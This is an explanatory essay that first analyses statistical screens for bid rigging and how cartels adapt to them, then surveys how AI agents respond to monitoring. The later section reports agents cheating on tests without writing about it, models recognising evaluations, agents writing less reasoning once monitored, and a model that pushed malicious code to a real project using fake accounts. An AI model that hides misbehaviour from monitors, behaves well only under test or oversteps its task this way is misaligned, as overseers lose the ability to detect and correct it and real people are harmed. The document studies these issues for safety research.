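Without the backlog test, the case for concealment depends heavily on prices not falling. With so few groups, the economists could have missed a modest fall, or a large one in two or three groups. They concede in the 2023 draft that a breakdown of collusion is "difficult to rule out completely". Still, a breakdown would not explain why more firms made bids that were bound to lose. Concealment is a much more likely explanation because it accounts for the invalid bids, the steady prices and the better test results.

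### Passing one screen and failing another

Bidding above the reserve price is close to not bidding, and investigators have long treated it as a sign of collusion when qualified firms stay out of a tender. The treated firms replaced a pattern that only a new statistical test could find with one that a procurement official could count by hand. Kawai and Nakabayashi call the new pattern, if anything, a more blatant form of collusion.

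An invalid bid is weak evidence by itself, since an honest firm can misjudge a secret reserve price. But if an authority ran both screens, the ring would have to lower its winning bid or risk being flagged. If B had to make a valid bid of 189 and still score at least 5 percent below A, A would have to cut its price from 170.2 to about 162, which would save the ministry about 5 percent. When the ring faced only the price test, it escaped without lowering its winning bid.

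The experiment supports only part of this argument. Firms passed a screen they knew about in a way that exposed them to another. Nobody told them that anyone was counting invalid bids, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if they had known about both screens. They might have cut the price, as in the example, or let the member with the best proposal win more often, which would have reduced the need for high cover bids but made it harder to take turns winning.

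### How much weight the result can bear

The main statistical result is fragile. The 4.8 percent figure counts only assignments that show an equally large fall in the treated groups. Including equally large rises would roughly double it, because swapping the treated and control groups turns every fall into a rise. The evidence has also weakened with each draft. In January 2023 Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) reported an effect significant at the 1 percent level, and by September the level was 3.1 percent. Both drafts measured changes in the t-statistic, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the intercept. The 2024 paper uses the intercept itself, which is a better measure but gives the weakest result. The *Journal of Political Economy* has since accepted the paper, according to the February/March 2026 issue of the Japanese magazine *Keizai Seminar*.

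Before sending the letters, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2019, *Firm Response to Analysis of Bidding Data*) registered three main outcomes: the winning bid, the number of bidders and the "bidding pattern". The winning bid did not change, and "bidding pattern" could cover many statistics. They had a clear reason to choose the intercept, because they had shown it to the firms, but they had not committed to it in the registration.

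The letters also put unusually little pressure on the firms. They came from academics, who could not fine anyone, and there was no press coverage like the coverage that preceded the change in NASDAQ quotes. A firm that received the same charts from the competition authority might have stopped colluding, confessed or hidden its conduct more carefully. Nakabayashi concludes that companies that collude as a matter of policy will not correct themselves and that only severe punishment will make them comply. The experiment supports the first claim for small Japanese builders, but it did not test punishment.

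The economists have since tried writing to the buyers. Kawai, Kono and Nakabayashi (2024), in *How Municipalities Respond to Evidence of Bid-Rigging*, registered a trial covering 55 Japanese municipalities with signs of active bidding rings. They planned to send their evidence to officials and legislators in 28 of them and follow the bids until March 2026. They have not posted results, but Kawai (2026), in *データに潜む談合の痕跡を探る* ("Searching for traces of bid rigging hidden in data"), reports that one such letter led a municipality to open an internal audit, which uncovered bid rigging, and a legal case followed.

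## Screens that backfire and tests that honest firms pass

The Japanese firms that received letters seem to have passed the screen without giving up any profit. A badly designed screen can even help a cartel. Cartels need a way to punish members who cheat, and an authority that fines firms for the wrong pattern may provide one. Economists have shown how this can happen and have proposed a class of tests that avoids it.

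### How a fine can hold a cartel together

Invented numbers make an example from Ortner and colleagues easier to follow. Two firms bid for a series of identical contracts. The work costs them nothing, the buyer will pay at most 100, and a coin toss settles ties. The discount factor is 0.4, so each firm values profit on the next contract at 40 percent of the same profit on this one.

If both firms agree to bid 100, each expects to earn 50 per contract. Over all future contracts this is worth:

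50 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4² × 50 + … = 50 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 83.3

A firm that bids slightly less than 100 wins the current contract and earns almost 100. Its rival then bids zero on every later contract, so the cheat earns nothing more, but almost 100 is still better than the 83.3 from keeping to the agreement. A lower agreed price would reduce both figures in proportion, so no agreement holds and competition drives the price to zero.

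Now suppose an authority announces that it will examine the winning bids after the third contract and fine both firms 150 if it finds a lasting rise or fall of more than 5. Such changes often mark the start or end of a cartel, so it is sensible to look for them. But the firms can now agree to bid 100 on the first two contracts and 95 on the third, and to bid zero if anyone cheats. The table shows what a firm expects to earn from each contract onwards.

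| Contract | If it keeps to the agreement | If it undercuts its rival |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.6 | 76 |
| Second | 69 | 40 |
| Third | 47.5 | −55 |

Cheating is no longer profitable. A firm that undercuts on the first contract still earns almost 100, but the price then falls to zero, and two contracts later the authority fines the firm 150, which is equivalent to 0.4² × 150 = 24 at the time of the first contract. On the third contract, the firms can no longer retaliate before the test, so they bid 95, the lowest bid that is not itself a fall of more than 5. If no firm cheats, they all pass the test and pay no fine.

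The threat has a weakness, because retaliation also brings a fine on the firm that was cheated. The two firms might therefore prefer to forgive the cheating and keep the price up. However, Ortner and colleagues cite McCutcheon (1997), which suggests that antitrust oversight can make firms less willing to renegotiate after someone cheats.

Harrington finds a similar effect in his 2004 model, where price changes make customers suspicious. A member that cheats sets off a price war, and the fall in prices may expose the earlier collusion. In the earlier price-war example, a cheat gains 60 and loses about 49 over three periods of war, so it still comes out ahead. An expected fine of 12 would raise the loss to about 61 and make cheating unprofitable.

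Harrington proves that antitrust law can eventually lead a cartel to charge more than it would if collusion were legal. This happens when steady prices carry no risk of detection and the fear of cheating would otherwise keep the price below the most profitable level. The cartel may charge less at first, because it has to raise the price slowly. If an informer could expose it even while prices are steady, the expected fine also makes collusion less attractive, and the overall effect is unclear. If the chance of detection does not depend on prices, antitrust law lowers the price throughout.

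Cyrenne (1999), in *On antitrust enforcement and the deterrence of collusive behaviour*, had reached a similar result by adding a fine to Green and Porter's model of price wars. As Harrington describes it, the start of a price war always exposes the cartel, and a larger fine leads to a higher average price. Harrington finds this account of detection unconvincing because a tiny price fall exposes the cartel if it crosses the level that triggers a war, while a large fall that stops just above that level does not. But he accepts the general point that a fine can discourage cheating on the cartel.

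The fine has to fall mostly on cheats, however. Herre and Wambach (2007), in *The Impact of Antitrust Policy on Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, study two firms that cannot see each other's prices or sales. Demand sometimes vanishes, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether this is the reason or its rival has undercut it. The authority discovers the cartel only if a member reports it, so the firms can agree to report themselves whenever one of them sells nothing. They can sustain collusion if:

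δ ≥ (1 − φ) ÷ (2(1 − α) − φ)

Here δ is the discount factor, α is the chance that demand vanishes, and φ is the fine divided by the extra profit from cheating once. The formula applies when φ is below 1 and α is at most one half. Without a fine, firms with a discount factor of 0.4 can never collude. With a fine half as large as the gain from cheating, they can collude if demand vanishes in no more than one period in eight. If it vanishes more often, they pay too many fines for bad luck. The model shows how a fine can replace part of a price war, though few real cartels would report themselves like this.

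### Tests that a competing firm passes

In the example with two firms, a member that stopped colluding still had to pay the fine. An authority can remove this threat by using a test that a firm passes whenever it competes, whatever its rivals do.

Ortner and colleagues call a firm competitive if each of its bids maximises its expected profit on that contract, given how its rivals bid. The rivals may be colluding. A test is asymptotically safe if, for every competitive firm:

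probability of passing ≥ 1 − G(M)

M is the number of tenders the authority examines, and G(M) is an upper limit on the false-positive rate that shrinks to zero as M grows. The condition must hold in every environment the authority thinks possible. An environment consists of how firms' costs vary, what firms know about one another, and the cost of preparing a bid.

Such a test cannot create new ways to collude. Imagine an agreement that holds only because of the test. Some member would gain by cheating if there were no fine. That member can cheat and then compete on all the tenders that the authority will examine, in which case it fails with a probability of at most G(M). The agreement therefore holds only if:

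profit from agreement − expected fine ≥ profit from cheating, then competing − G(M) × fine

The expected fine on the left cannot be negative, so removing it gives:

profit from agreement ≥ profit from cheating, then competing − G(M) × fine

As the authority examines more tenders, the last term disappears, leaving the condition the agreement would have to meet if there were no authority. So with enough data, a safe test cannot make an agreement work that would otherwise fail, though it can make some agreements impossible.

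Suppose that, in the earlier two-firm example, a safe test wrongly fails a competing firm once in a thousand times and the fine is still 150. A firm that cheats on the agreement and then competes expects to pay at most 0.15 in fines, so undercutting is worth about 99.85, compared with 83.3 for colluding. The agreement collapses, as it would without a test.

Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Online Appendix*, put the same idea in terms of the worst punishment a cartel can impose on a member. A member can always compete, so the cartel cannot push that member's expected profit below zero by more than the small expected cost of a mistaken fine. They caution that a small change in this minimum profit might in principle have a larger effect on the profits a cartel can sustain.

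Honest firms lose at most G(M) times the fine on average. Since the test makes collusion no more profitable and competition hardly less profitable, it gives firms almost no new reason to form a cartel. These results assume that the authority examines a long series of tenders and that a much longer series comes before it, so they offer little reassurance about a test based on six tenders next month.

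### A limit on near-ties

A test that every firm passed would be safe but would catch no cartels, so Ortner and colleagues derive a safe test that resembles the variance screen but is applied to each firm separately. It counts narrow losses, which are tenders the firm lost by less than some small amount Δ. A competing firm should have few of these, because it could have won them by bidding slightly less.

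Let c be the cost of the work, κ the cost of preparing a bid, and D(b) the chance of winning with a bid of b. A firm bids only if it expects to recover the cost of preparation, so D(b) × (b − c) must be at least κ. Since D(b) cannot exceed 1, the margin b − c must also be at least κ. If b is the firm's best bid, cutting it by Δ cannot increase its expected profit:

D(b − Δ) × (b − c − Δ) ≤ D(b) × (b − c)

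Rearranging this gives:

D(b − Δ) − D(b) ≤ D(b − Δ) × Δ ÷ (b − c) ≤ Δ ÷ κ

The left side is the chance of a narrow loss, so that chance cannot exceed Δ ÷ κ. Ortner and colleagues cite the estimate above that preparing a bid costs at least 2.2 percent of the engineer's estimate. If the reserve price is close to the engineer's estimate and Δ is 0.5 percent of the reserve price, a competing firm should narrowly lose at most about 23 percent of its tenders (0.5 ÷ 2.2).

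This limit is generous. Suppose a firm bids on 100 contracts worth about $1 million each, spends $22,000 on every bid and wins 20. It must earn at least $110,000 on each win to recover its $2.2 million in preparation costs. If it had narrowly lost even two tenders, it could have cut every bid by $5,000, won 22 contracts and earned $2.31 million. A firm with the same prospects in every tender would therefore have at most one narrow loss. The authority has to allow more because it does not know each firm's prospects, which also vary from tender to tender.

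It must also allow for luck by setting the cut-off above 23 percent. Ortner and colleagues prove an upper limit on the false-positive rate. With a cut-off of 33 percent, that limit is 59 percent for a firm with 100 tenders, 12 percent with 400 and 0.5 percent with 1,000. The actual rates would usually be much lower, but the guarantee is weak for a firm that seldom bids.

The test is safe only if the authority is right about the cost of preparing a bid. If preparation costs nothing, two honest firms with the same known costs may undercut each other until they tie on every contract. Firms that sell a standard product from a price list can prepare a bid very cheaply, so an authority that assumed a cost of 2.2 percent could wrongly flag them.

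### When a test makes collusion impossible

Ortner and colleagues prove that the near-tie test can destroy some cartels even if they adapt to it. In their example, two firms can do the work at no cost but must pay κ to prepare each bid. The buyer cancels the tender if only one firm bids, so the firms cannot save money by taking turns to stay away. (North Carolina, for example, requires at least three bids for public construction work.)

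Without the test, the firms earn the most when both bid the reserve price of 100. This agreement holds if the discount factor is at least 1 ÷ (2(1 − κ)), which is about 0.511 when preparation costs 2.2 percent of the reserve price. At exactly this value, a member earns the same by cheating as by complying, so any fall in the cartel's profit will break the agreement.

To pass the near-tie test, the firms must keep their bids apart in many tenders. The loser cannot bid above the reserve price, so the winner must bid below it. A 1 percent price cut reduces the gain from cheating by about 1 percent, but it reduces the cartel's profit by more than that, because the two firms still have to spend 4.4 on preparing bids. Members therefore have less to lose by cheating and will keep to the agreement only at an even lower price. That reduces the profit they can expect on earlier contracts, and the effect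 repeats back to the first contract, until collusion is worth almost nothing.

The theorem shows that a safe test can stop a cartel that adapts, but the effect can be very small. With a cut-off of 23 percent, each firm can narrowly lose 23 percent of the tenders, so the cartel can still charge almost 100 in 46 percent of them. It has to charge 99.5 or less in the other 54 percent, which lowers its average price only to about 99.73. The proof then rules out collusion only for discount factors between about 0.51125 and 0.51128. Slightly more patient firms could accept the 0.27 drop in average price and keep colluding, so the test would stop very few cartels in this example.

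### A minimum number of close wins

A ring can pass the near-tie test by keeping its losing bids well above the winning one. But this creates missing bids, which can themselves be the basis of a safe test. The authority takes a firm's past bids and counts how many tenders it would still have won if it had bid, say, 1 percent more and its rivals had bid the same. It then calculates:

elasticity = (log of wins at the higher bid − log of actual wins) ÷ log 1.01

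A firm fails if this elasticity is clearly above −1. Suppose a firm won 200 contracts at $1 million each, for a total of $200 million, and would have lost only one of them by bidding 1 percent higher. It would then have received 199 × $1.01 million, or about $201 million, for less work. A firm that was competing rather than colluding would have raised its bids. The elasticity here is −0.5, so the firm fails. It would have passed if the higher bids had lost it two or more contracts.

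The authority does not need to know the firm's costs, because doing fewer jobs never costs more in this model. It also does not need to know what preparing a bid costs. Ortner and colleagues note that the test is safe without any restriction on the environment. The Tsuchiura bids fail the test because they include almost no near-ties.

The two tests work in opposite directions. The next table covers 100 tenders for one member of a hypothetical five-firm ring. The firm wins 20 of them.

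| How the ring bids | Narrow losses (limit 23) | Wins lost by bidding 1% more (minimum 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bid is within 0.5% of the reserve price | 80 | 20 | Fails the near-tie test |
| Losing bids are at least 3% above the winner's | 0 | 0 | Fails the missing-bids test |
| As above, but one loser bids close to the winner in every twentieth tender | 1 | 1 | Passes both |

A ring that knows only about the near-tie test may overcorrect and fail the other test. If it knows about both, it can pass them with an occasional close bid and keep almost the same price. In those tenders, it has to tell one losing bidder roughly what the winning bid will be. That would be a drawback for a ring like the one in Kumatori, which kept winning bids secret from its members, but it would arise on only one contract in twenty. The pair of tests is therefore much better at catching a ring that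 reacts to one of them than a ring that has studied both.

### Combining safe and unsafe tests

An authority can combine safe tests into one that is still safe. If one test wrongly flags 1 percent of honest firms and another wrongly flags 2 percent, an authority that flags any firm failing either test will wrongly flag at most 3 percent. A ring then has to pass both tests to avoid being flagged.

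The authority can also combine a safe test with an unsafe one, as long as it flags only firms that fail both. If the unsafe test wrongly flags 30 percent of honest firms and the safe one 1 percent, the combination still flags at most 1 percent. Ortner and colleagues suggest starting with a simple screen, such as one for unusually high prices, and applying a safe test only to the suspects. This saves work and protects honest firms, but a ring can escape by passing either test.

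Most of the familiar screens are unsafe by themselves, according to Ortner and colleagues.

| Screen | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden price changes | No | An honest firm's bids may jump when its rivals start a price war |
| Coefficient of variation and relative distance | Unlikely | They judge a whole tender, which may include honest bidders |
| Whether firms with less recent work win more often | Unlikely | A ring's bids can make an honest rival's wins follow the same pattern |
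| Exchangeability | No | An honest firm and a ring member with the same costs bid differently |
| Conditional independence | Yes, if costs are independent once measured factors are accounted for | A firm that communicates with nobody bids independently |

A ring could use the exchangeability test against a member that cheats. If firm A's bids rise with distance and firm B's fall, firm C cannot match both, so it fails the test however it bids. An honest firm might also copy the ring's bidding to avoid suspicion, which would raise prices further.

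Some of these screens have safe alternatives. The near-tie and missing-bids tests look for much the same patterns as the coefficient of variation and relative distance, but firm by firm. Comparing the backlogs of narrow winners and narrow losers, as described earlier, is a safe way to check whether firms are taking turns.

An unsafe test does not always help cartels. Porter and Zona's test checks whether losing bids respond to costs. An honest firm facing a ring might fail it because the firm profits most by following the ring's prices instead of its own costs. But the firm can always bid in line with its costs and pass without losing money, so a ring cannot use the test as a threat. A safe test can still miss a cartel. Most pairs of firms in the Ticino cartel passed the test for conditional independence.

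### What a pass or a failure is worth

A cartel that survives a safe test will usually pass it. If its members expected to pay more in fines than they could earn by colluding, they would compete instead. Suppose the fine is 50 times the most that a firm could earn from collusion. A member can then be at most 2 percentage points more likely to fail than an honest firm, so if honest firms fail 1 percent of the time, members fail at most 3 percent of the time. The authority will therefore see few failures whether it has stopped the cartels or they have learned to pass. Most of the cartels it catches will not have known about the test or will have misjudged it.

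A ring that rescales honest bids also passes the missing-bids test. In the earlier example, raising the winning bid by 1 percent takes it from 100 to 101 in the honest tender, still below the next bid of 104, and from 118 to 119.2 in the rigged one, still below 122.7. Scaling all the bids in a tender by the same factor never changes whether the raised bid would still win, so the elasticity does not change.

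As with other tests, an authority can catch this ring only if it rules out the higher costs that would explain the ring's bids. If it rules them out wrongly, honest firms may fail the test. An authority that considers more environments possible protects more honest firms but also lets more rings through.

A failed test does not prove collusion either. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point out that an honest firm may make mistakes or misjudge its rivals. It may also look beyond the current contract, bidding low to gain experience or high because it already has a lot of work. The definition of a competitive firm leaves out such motives, and Chassang and Ortner treat how to include them as an open question. Most firms that want experience should still pass the missing-bids test. Such a firm bids as if the work cost it less, which alone would make it fail only if it valued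 the experience at more than the entire cost of the job.

Chassang and Ortner hope that safe tests will help plaintiffs in American civil cases. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs have needed more than evidence that firms behaved alike to get access to the firms' internal documents. A failed safe test is stronger evidence because competition cannot easily explain it. But firms that collude only tacitly can fail the test without breaking the law.

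As with any screen, failing the test is also weaker evidence of collusion when cartels are rare. Chassang and Ortner observe that courts cannot deter collusion completely, because they punish only when they think guilt is likely enough. If no firms colluded, a court would treat every failed test as a false positive, and firms could start colluding with little fear of punishment.

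## How AI agents respond to being monitored

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps by running code, searching the web or sending messages. Its developers cannot guarantee that it will do only what they intended, so they use a monitor, which is a person, program or model that checks the agent's actions, outputs or written reasoning for misbehaviour.

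An agent can end up passing a monitor in three ways. Developers may train it on the monitor's verdicts, they may discard the versions that the monitor flags, or the agent may recognise a test and behave differently during it. All three are forms of detection pressure, meaning any process that rewards or selects behaviour because it was not flagged. Only recognising a test requires anything like intent. Training and selection can produce an agent that hides misbehaviour even if it has no concept of a monitor.

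### What a monitor reads

The monitor is now often a second language model. It may review the agent's actions, chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The actions include tool calls, which are commands the agent sends to other software. The chain of thought is text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer.

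Suppose an agent has to repair a program and deletes a test that the program keeps failing. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the test was out of date. But if the agent first wrote that it couldn't find the fault and that deleting the test would hide it, a monitor that reads this reasoning can detect the cover-up. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitors reading the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

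The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model's chain of thought is useful evidence but an incomplete record, because the model does much of its computation without writing anything down, and what it writes need not match what it does. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. It also warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

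### Training on the monitor's verdict

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version compares each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

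Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the chain of thought, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The invented example below covers eight attempts at a programming task. An attempt earns 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In the last column, the developer also runs a monitor on the chain of thought and cancels the reward for any attempt the monitor flags.

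| Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage, no monitor | Advantage, flags cancel the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes the tests | 1 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Honest, fails the tests | 3 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 3 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | +0.375 | +0.75 |

Training without a monitor reinforces open cheating. When a monitor is added, open cheating disappears, but training reinforces cheating that the model doesn't write down as much as it reinforces honest success, because both earn the same reward. This effect does not depend on the model detecting the monitor.

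Whether a model learns honesty or concealment depends on the task and the monitor. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, training can reinforce only unwritten cheating. If the monitor also caught half of the unwritten cheating, the average advantage of an unwritten cheating attempt would fall to about +0.3, while honest success would earn about +0.8, and honesty would become more common.

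*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites five studies, including one by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which training against a monitor could make the chain of thought less revealing. It also cites Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found the same effect when a reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the result. That fits the example, where the problem arises because cheating passes the tests and admitting it loses the reward. These findings show that concealment is a real danger, but not how often it would arise with a given monitor on a given task.

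### Concealment without a monitor

Yan and Hewitt's own experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat without writing about it even when no monitor has influenced its training. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point. In each pair, the control's reward matched its instructions, while the other model's faulty reward favoured something else. Both rewards depended only on the final answer.

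They used three starting models and three tasks, then had another language model read the chains of thought and judge whether each model was pursuing the stated task. The ranges below cover the three starting models.

| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Controls that cheated | Others that cheated | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
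| Rate two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the answer by Google's Gemini to the one by Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some of the ten tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The percentages are shares of attempts. The score combines the monitor's two kinds of error:

score = adjusted share of cheating flagged × √(share of the control's attempts passed × share of the other model's honest attempts passed)

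The adjustment accounts for cheating that the control would also have done. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flagged each attempt with 50 percent probability would score between 0.25 and 0.34 on these tasks. The real monitor caught only 18 percent of the cheating and averaged 0.13, mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

On the word-limit task, the models reasoned mostly about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons about what its prompt asks for while still learning to maximise the reward. The reward didn't depend on the chain of thought, so training put no particular pressure on the models to make their reasoning match their answers.

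The monitor in this experiment had access to the task and the chain of thought but not the answer, which made its job harder than necessary. Counting the words in each answer would have caught every overlong one. The faulty rewards were also cruder than most accidental mistakes, since two of them reinforced doing the exact opposite of the instructions. Even so, a developer who finds unmentioned cheating can't assume that pressure from a monitor caused it.

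Training can also make reasoning more revealing. Yan and Hewitt showed another model a range of attempts with their rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They then put the best guess in the prompt during training, and the monitor's performance rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model trained this way wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." The method exposes cheating but is not designed to stop it.

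*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to make a model's reasoning more monitorable without using a monitor or examples labelled as cheating. It adds a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for helping a reader predict the model's output. The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This is encouraging evidence that the damage is reversible, at least in models that researchers damaged on purpose. But a model that describes its misbehaviour accurately is still misbehaving, so the result does not show a monitor making an agent honest.

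### Keeping the versions that pass

A developer can put selection pressure on a model without adding the monitor to the reward, by training several versions and keeping those that pass the monitor.

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model. Eighty behave well, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave in ways that the monitor seldom notices. The monitor flags 14 of the open offenders, 1 of the hidden ones and none of the well-behaved versions, and the developer discards those it flags. Of the 85 that remain, 5 misbehave, so the share of bad versions has fallen from 20 percent to 6 percent. But the monitor seldom notices the misbehaviour of 4 of those 5, compared with 5 of the original 20. Although no version has changed its behaviour, the average version is now better and the same monitor is much less useful for finding the problems that remain.

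One such choice affects a model much less than training does. Yan and Hewitt trained their programming models for 800 steps, and the reward adjusted the model at each step. But the effect of selection adds up if developers keep changing the data or the training method until the monitor stops raising flags. To withhold a monitor from both training and selection, developers therefore have to keep its results out of these decisions as well as out of the reward.

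The evidence for this route is indirect. Outsiders see the models that a company releases but usually not the versions it rejected, so they can't easily tell what the selection removed. If a company's newer models pass a test that older ones failed, the reason could be selection, better training, or an improved ability to recognise the test.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

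The best recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off for the test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

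Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

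With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people.

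A developer therefore can't find out what an agent will do in the middle of a long task just by asking it. Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. In runs where a model attacked, it wrote about harm to real people or systems between 11 and 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its bad arguments all supported carrying on with the task. Such reasoning could mislead a monitor even if the model didn't intend it to. The researchers add that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident at the company, since the model's reasoning would have justified its actions.

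The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and noted what the models wrote when they did not try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason written for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
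| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attempted it.

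Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also showed far more awareness that the challenge might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 wrote about that possibility in 2 percent of its runs. Suppose two models both attack 60 percent of the time when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the older model recognises 2 percent of tests and the newer one recognises 95 percent, the older one attacks in about 59 percent of tests and the newer one in 3 percent. The measured rate would fall by a factor of 20, although both models would behave identically outside a test.

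Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment, that is, to the newer models more reliably acting as intended. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reasons in the table don't settle the question, because a model that cared about the rules and a model that suspected a test could both write that an attack was out of scope. Comparing runs of one model that differ only in the realism of the setting would help.

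Researchers cannot measure awareness just by searching the chain of thought. Mythos 5 raised the idea that the challenge was a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, it gave that answer 45 percent of the time. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, so the true rate of awareness could lie between the two figures or outside them.

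A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real victim, which can make it look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated in the July incident, when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

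Newer models raise the subject even more often. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?"), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's latest findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

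The OpenAI result is the most direct example of an agent responding to a monitor, and the response leaves the monitor with less to read. The result doesn't prove that the agents were hiding anything. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test doesn't necessarily plan to deceive, either. It may have learned good conduct in training exercises that look like tests and fail to carry it over to ordinary work.

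### What monitors lose as models improve

Monitors can lose visibility even when a model is under no pressure and has nothing to hide, because a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out the steps leaves less for them to read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

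One of them is the need to write out working. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and measured how hard a problem each could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Models have also gained control over what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their lack of control as a safeguard, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning cannot easily keep a plan out of it. By December UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests gave explicit instructions, so they measure what models can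 do, not how often they do it unprompted.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's development affects its ability to reason without writing and its ability to control its written reasoning. The ability to reason without writing improves with better pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text generated by other models.

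A developer could keep every monitor out of training and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without writing out their reasoning. The correlation is strong, and this is bad for monitoring because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals.

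It can be hard to determine why a particular model is difficult to monitor. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much less monitorable than its predecessor's. According to the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, the company attributes this to greater capability and denies that direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture caused it. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider the pretraining data, which may now contain many accounts of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. A model could learn from those accounts that someone reads its reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation directly, but the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning makes it plausible that greater capability accounts for at least a large part of the change.

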